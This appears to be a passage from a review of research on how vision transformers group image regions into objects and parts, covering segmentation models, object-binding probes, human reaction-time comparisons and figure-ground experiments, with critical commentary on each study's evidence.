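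Ke, Mo and Yu (2022), in *Learning Hierarchical Image Segmentation for Recognition and by Recognition*, built the nesting into the model itself. Their model, CAST, starts with 196 small regions of similar colour instead of square patches. Between its Transformer layers, pooling steps reduce these to 64, 32, 16 and finally 8 segments. Each step assigns a fine segment *a* to a coarser segment *c* with a probability proportional to their similarity. If S contains the share of each pixel that belongs to each segment, and P the assignment probabilities, then

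Sₗ = Sₗ₋₁Pₗ

UnSAM and ULTra cluster after the model has finished, so the clustering cannot affect its output. In CAST, later layers receive only the coarser segments, so the model has to rely on the groups it has formed. Training on whole pictures shapes which segments merge, but the researchers fixed the number of levels and the nesting in advance. This makes CAST closer to a Tree Transformer than to a test of what ordinary attention contains.

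As a baseline, Ke and colleagues used an ordinary vision transformer trained on the same pictures and clustered its final vectors from fine to coarse. The table shows the mean overlap on PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with annotated parts.

| Model | Objects | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer, clustered afterwards | 25.3 | 11.7 |
| CAST | 29.7 | 13.2 |
| SAM, largest version | 22.0 | 12.1 |

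Clustering an ordinary model's vectors recovers most of what CAST finds, so the built-in hierarchy adds only a few points. The comparison with SAM is less informative because the test photographs come from ImageNet, which CAST trained on, whereas SAM learned to segment from SA-1B. A separate model also had to name every segment before scoring, and in one picture it labelled a person's outline as a fish because a fish in front of the person had shaped the outline.

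None of these scores tests the nesting, because average recall and mean overlap are computed from each mask separately. A method that finds a dog and its head would get the same score whether or not it linked the two. A direct test would check whether the head merges with the body before either merges with the grass. It would also run the same clustering on an untrained model and on colour alone, as controls like those used for sentence trees. Such a test would still measure agreement with annotators, which does not establish that the groups match human perception.

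### Matching parts across pictures

Giving the wing the same label in every photograph is harder than finding it in one. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Part-DINO, a method that does this without further training. Part-DINO removes the background with a mask from SAM 3 and divides the object into small regions along contrast edges. Within each region, it averages the vectors from DINOv2, a newer version of DINO with register tokens. K-means clustering then sorts the regions from many pictures into a preset number of parts, and each region in a new picture gets the label of the nearest cluster.

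The main score is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the method and the annotators agree on whether pairs of pixels belong to the same part. It is fairer than plain overlap because it corrects for chance, so random labels score about 0. The table shows results on photographs of birds with 16 parts.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Clustering DINO patches | 26.1 |
| The same, with SAM's foreground mask | 35.1 |
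| Part-DINO | 46.0 |
| MPAE, a network trained to find parts | 66.6 |

About 9 points of the 20-point gap between simple clustering and Part-DINO came with the foreground mask, which a supervised model supplied. The position of the edges also affected the score, which was 39.0 when the researchers took the edges from similarities between DINO vectors instead of image contrast.

They trace this to the square patches. In a sample of 26,459 foreground patches, 21.9% contained pixels from more than one part, and the closer a patch was to a boundary, the less clearly its vector matched a single part. DINO's vectors therefore show which regions belong together better than they show the boundaries between parts.

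The result also depends on the type of picture. On photographs of faces, clustering DINO patches scored close to 0 even with the foreground mask, while Part-DINO scored 25.2 and MPAE 60.3. Rawlekar and colleagues ran the clustering separately for 4, 8 and 16 parts. Nothing forces each of the 16 parts to fit inside one of the 4, so these results are evidence that the vectors contain parts, but not a hierarchy of parts.

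## Whether image groupings match human perception

Agreement with annotators' masks does not show that a model groups a scene the way people do when they look at it. What psychologists call perceptual organisation includes grouping, in which people see separate elements as one unit because they look alike (similarity), lie close together (proximity) or suggest a complete outline despite its gaps (closure). People also separate figure from ground, seeing one side of an edge as an object and the other as background. They tend to see convex regions as the object. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century described many of these tendencies.

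Researchers have looked for the same tendencies in vision transformers, but many measured hidden states or keys rather than attention weights.

### Artificial displays

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that the name "attention" is misleading. In the attention formula, a patch receives the most information from patches whose keys match its query. Its vector moves towards theirs, so Mehrani and Tsotsos expect matching patches to end up with similar vectors, a form of grouping by similarity. Human attention selects part of a scene for further processing, and a person's goals influence the selection through feedback. A vision transformer processes a picture in one pass from the first layer to the last, without such feedback, so it could at most reproduce attention triggered by the picture itself, as when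 a single red dot stands out among green ones.

To test for grouping, they showed five families of vision transformers pictures with four rows of shapes. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one feature, such as hue, size or orientation. They measured the output of each attention layer, not the weights. For each number in the output vectors, they took the average over each group's shapes, A₁ and A₂, and computed

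grouping index = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

If the average is .60 for red shapes and .30 for blue ones, the index is .33. In a standard vision transformer, the mean index was above .2 in every layer and for every feature. Mehrani and Tsotsos take this as evidence of grouping, but comparing the index with zero is a very weak test. The index cannot be negative, and any network that responds differently to red and blue gets a positive score, even if it processes every shape separately. An untrained network would be a better comparison than zero.

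They then tested whether the odd item in a display stands out. They averaged an attention layer's output into a single map of the picture and checked whether the map's highest point was the odd item. If it wasn't, they masked that point and checked the next highest. In most models, searching the last layer's attention output this way found the odd item no more often than chance. In photographs, the other objects usually had higher values than the odd one. The hidden states generally did better than chance on the artificial displays, so the models had some information about the odd item even though attention did not highlight it.

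A patch can also attend strongly to one that looks nothing like it, just as "the" attends to "dog" in the invented table. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) analysed the query and key matrices and found that early layers attend more to similar patches, especially in models trained to classify pictures. Later layers attend more to dissimilar patches, which can provide context.

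*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used classic illusions instead. Its main model was an MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden image patches. In the Kanizsa illusion, three discs with a wedge cut out of each make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. The researchers reduced the activations of one attention head to three numbers per position and displayed them as colours. The triangle appeared as a separate region only when the wedges lined up. Along a dotted curve, the dots and the gaps between them had similar activations. When a convex and a concave region shared an edge, the model's activations usually marked the convex one as the object. In one picture, adding a border reversed the figure and the ground, as it tends to do for people.

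These examples are suggestive, but they come from selected heads and a few handmade pictures. Li, Wen and colleagues call their evidence correlational.

### Predicting how long people take

If a model groups as people do, scenes that are hard for people should be hard for the model too. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 72 students. The students looked at a photograph with two dots on it and pressed a button to say whether the dots were on the same object. One dot was always in the centre, and the other was either close to it or far away. Each of the 255 photographs had four versions, which made 1,020 trials.

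The students answered correctly 90% of the time. They were faster when both dots were on one object, and faster still when the dots were also close together. When the dots were on different objects, distance made little difference. Some psychologists explain this pattern by supposing that attention spreads gradually through an object from the point where a person is looking.

Adeli and colleagues built a simple version of this process on top of vision transformers:

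1. Compute the similarity between every two patches from their keys, queries or values in the last layer.
2. Start with the patch under the central dot.
3. Average the similarity maps of all patches in the group so far, and add the connected patches whose average is above a threshold.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat. The number of steps until the group reaches the second dot is the predicted reaction time.

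Suppose the central dot is on a dog's head. The head has a similarity of .85 to the ear and .65 to the body, and the ear and body have a similarity of .55. If the threshold starts at .80 and falls by .15 per step, the ear joins the group in the first step. The body's average similarity to the group is then .60, which is below the second threshold of .65, so the body joins in the third step, when the threshold is .50.

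With DINOv2's queries, the predictions had a rank correlation of .25 with the students' reaction times. MAE and the original DINO each reached .23 at best. Two convolutional networks, which have no attention and combine each position only with its neighbours at each layer, scored .12 and .10. Reaction times are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach 1. When the researchers later split the students in half, the two groups' average times had a correlation of only .42.

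When the dots were on different objects, the algorithm still took longer to reach more distant dots, whereas the students' times hardly changed. The gradual spreading is part of the added algorithm. The vision transformer only supplies the similarities, which are not attention weights.

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on what appear to be the same human data. This time they trained a small network that took as input the final vectors of the two patches under the dots. They trained one version on about 30,000 automatically generated examples to decide whether the dots were on the same object. They trained another on 90% of the human trials to predict reaction times, and tested it on the remaining 10%. The table shows the correlation with human reaction times divided by the .42 ceiling.

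| Model | Training | Same-object accuracy | Correlation, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 vision transformer | no labels | 91.9% | .83 |
| DINOv2 vision transformer | no labels | 89.0% | .77 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt (convolutional) | copied a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% | .76 |
| MAE vision transformer | no labels | 80.7% | .74 |
| DINO vision transformer | no labels | 76.5% | .71 |
| Vision transformer | labels, large dataset | 72.2% | .59 |
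| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | labels, large dataset | 67.4% | .56 |

DINOv3 was about as accurate as the students. Its predictions correlated with their times overall and within each of the four types of trial, where the correlations were between .32 and .43. The overall correlation was therefore not due only to DINOv3 detecting the distance between the dots and whether they were on the same object. Its vectors also contain information about what makes a particular scene hard to group.

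The researchers also tested what drives the match by retraining the last layer of two vision transformers, originally trained with labels, to reproduce DINOv3's similarities between patches. The correlation with human times rose from .59 to .72 in one model and from .59 to .70 in the other. Training them to copy DINOv3's summary token instead brought no improvement. This is good evidence that similarities between patches matter for the match with people. The study did not measure attention weights, so it provides little evidence about them.

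### Decoding which patches share an object

To group a scene, a model has to register which patches belong together, a problem that cognitive scientists call object binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decode this from pairs of hidden states, x and y. Their best probe had the form

p(same object) = σ( (W₁x) · (W₂y) + b )

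where σ turns any number into a probability, and the matrices and *b* are learned from annotated photographs. An attention head computes its raw scores in much the same way, with a query matrix and a key matrix in place of W₁ and W₂. If the probe works, a head could in principle compute the same thing.

Since most pairs of patches belong to different objects, always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

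| Large model | Probe accuracy | Gain over always answering "different" |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
| Trained with labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| MAE | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

The pairwise probe did better than a probe that assigned each patch to a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes. So the hidden states contain information beyond the type of object. In a test picture with several red cars, the pairwise probe distinguished individual cars best in DINOv2's middle layers. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together as one object.

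Li, Salehi and colleagues conclude that this signal guides attention. Their direct evidence is a correlation between the probe's scores and the attention weights, which was .16 and .20 in the two middle-layer examples they show. A correlation of .20 accounts for only 4% of the variation. Distance could explain part of the correlation, because nearby patches are more likely to share an object and may attend to each other just because they are close.

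They also disrupted the signal in layer 18 of DINOv2 by taking the part of each hidden state that the probe reads and shuffling it among the picture's patches. They then retrained the part of the system that labels the picture and measured the overlap with annotated masks. The overlap fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% for object classes. DINO's own training loss rose from .618 to .675. Giving each patch more of its object's average signal instead raised the overlap for individual objects from 35.1% to 37.0%.

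The model's output therefore depends on the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. It is less certain that the output depends on binding in particular, because the probe may also read other information, such as position or texture. Shuffling an equally large part of the vectors, one that the probe ignores, would help separate the two. The researchers write that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

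Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined what the probe detects. For two patches of the same object at a distance of *d* patches, the probability that the probe groups them is roughly

P(*d*) = *a*e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

The first term fades with distance at a rate set by λ, while *c* is a floor that remains at any distance. In DINOv3, on photographs from the COCO collection, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about .43. The probability fell from .69 for the closest pairs to .44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so .44 means that it slightly favoured "different" for distant patches of one object. CLIP gave similar results, but the probe hardly worked in MAE.

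Singal finds the fading unsurprising, since neighbouring patches have similar vectors anyway, and puts more weight on the floor, which seems to reflect object class. When two patches came from different objects, the probe wrongly grouped them 12 to 13 percentage points more often if the objects were of the same class. The difference was about 5 or 6 points for a simple similarity measure. High overall accuracy can therefore come largely from nearby pairs and from class, whereas people can easily tell two neighbouring zebras apart. Once Singal compared objects of equal size, partly hidden objects were grouped about as well as fully visible ones, which is closer to human perception.

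### Telling individuals apart by attention weights

Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, controlled for distance and class in a test that included attention weights. They compared pairs of patches on the same object with pairs on two objects of the same class in the same picture. They matched the two kinds of pairs by using equal numbers of each for every distance and direction between the patches. Distance alone gets an AUC of .79 on unmatched pairs from COCO and .50 after matching. AUC is the probability that a same-object pair scores higher than a different-object pair, so .50 is chance.

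They chose the best head or layer for each measure on 102 pictures and tested it on other pictures. The table shows results for 1,414 COCO photographs. They compared hidden states and values by cosine similarity, without a trained probe.

| Model | Hidden states | Values | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | .565 | .616 | .738 |
| DINOv3 | .602 | .606 | .765 |
| MAE | .610 | .659 | .765 |
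| CLIP | .611 | .631 | .746 |
| Trained with labels | .594 | .592 | .625 |

This is strong evidence that attention can separate individual objects better than a rule based on distance. Picking the best of many heads does not explain attention's advantage over values, because the researchers picked the best head for values in the same way. MAE, which looked weak in both probe studies, is among the best models here. The studies used different tests and different sizes of MAE, but the contrast suggests that a probe on hidden states can miss grouping that appears in attention weights.

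Patches of one object also tend to attend to the same region, even if they don't attend to each other. Sabri and colleagues call the average position of a patch's attention its address:

address(*i*) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · position(*j*)

A patch's address is the average position of the image patches it attends to, weighted by attention. The weights cover only image patches and sum to 1, so a patch that gives half its weight to column 2 and half to column 6 has its address in column 4. In one DINOv2 head, a person's head and torso usually had similar addresses, while the same body parts of two people had different ones, with an AUC of .935. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a picture, each copy had its own address, which moved with the copy.

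They traced these addresses to the way queries interact with position. Averaged over many pictures, the keys in this head vary smoothly with row *r* and column *c*, so each query produces a map of preferred positions:

F(*r*, *c*) = α*r* + β*c* + γ*r*² + δ*c*² + ε*rc*

If β is 4, δ is −1 and the other coefficients are 0, the score 4*c* − *c*² is highest at *c* = 2, so the patch will tend to attend near that column. A fixed rule based on a patch's own position can't explain the result, because the ability to separate objects fell close to chance when the researchers took the coefficients from a different picture.

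In 215 scenes with several people, the researchers changed the query of a patch on one person to give it the five coefficients of a patch on another. The head's attention moved towards the second person. Equally large changes that left the coefficients unchanged had little effect. This shows that the coefficients control the head's attention, but not how much the model depends on the head. Later heads that distinguish individuals still favoured the first person, and the experiment did not measure changes in the model's output.

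### Changing figure and ground

In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) measured the output of BEiT, a model that learns to fill in hidden patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes. They generated 10,000 pictures of a black dart, which is a triangle with a notch in one side, and hid the patches containing the notch. BEiT usually completed the triangle instead of restoring the notch, in line with the human preference for convex objects.

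To find the source of this preference, they projected each head's output onto the codes for black and white patches. The model as a whole showed no clear preference until the last layer, and heads in the later layers had effects in both directions. But one head in the first layer consistently favoured the triangle slightly. When they multiplied its output by 0.3, the predictions shifted towards restoring the notch.

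This is direct evidence that a single attention head can affect how a model completes a shape, but weaker evidence that the head's function is to prefer convex figures. Reducing a first-layer head's output changes the input to every later layer, so the model might leave the notch white only because it lost some information about the black shape. Reducing other first-layer heads by the same amount, and testing shapes whose correct completion is convex, would help rule this out. Arnold and Gröbner studied only one model and only artificial shapes. They also scaled the head's whole output, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of its attention weights.

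### Similar results without attention

Some networks without attention show the same human-like grouping effects, so these effects need not come from attention. Li, Wen and colleagues compared an MAE vision transformer with ConvNeXt-MAE, a convolutional network that also learned by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures. In 1,495 photographs, the main direction of variation in the activations clearly separated objects from background in both networks.

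They also tested sensitivity to the overall layout of a picture. Models and 32 people had to pick the odd one out of three images, one intact and two with similar local textures but a scrambled layout. Networks trained with labels mostly did worse than people, and the vision transformers were not consistently better than the convolutional networks. Both kinds of network scored higher than people after MAE training, but their scores fell when they were trained further to classify pictures.

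In the reaction-time study, the convolutional version of DINOv3 matched people slightly better than the MAE vision transformer did. The convolutional DINOv3 was trained to copy a transformer, so it may have learned its grouping from that transformer, but ConvNeXt-MAE had no such teacher. However, a convolutional network trained with the original DINO method did poorly in the 2023 study, so training without labels is not always enough to produce human-like grouping.

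Attention is therefore not necessary for these effects, and the training task seems to matter at least as much. A vision transformer may still use attention to produce them, but showing this requires experiments on its heads. Similar results also don't imply that the networks process images as people do, since human vision uses feedback and takes time, while the networks here make a single pass.

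### Objects and their parts

Nearly all of this work tests whether two places in an image belong to the same object, which is a yes-or-no question. A hierarchy also requires the model to distinguish a dog's head from its body while grouping both as parts of the same dog.

The few results on parts test only whether a model groups them into the whole object. Singal found that the probe grouped a patch on a part, such as the handle of a mug, with a patch on the rest of the object as often as it grouped two patches within the whole. Similarly, a person's head and torso share addresses. Both results show that parts are grouped with the right object, but a model that ignored the boundaries between parts would produce the same results.

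Researchers could use the two-dot task to test for nesting by placing the dots on the same part, on two parts of one object or on two objects, while keeping the distance between them the same. Adeli and colleagues noticed that people take longer when the dots are on parts with different textures. A model with human-like nesting should group patches most strongly within a part, less across parts of one object and least across objects, even when the parts have the same colour and texture.
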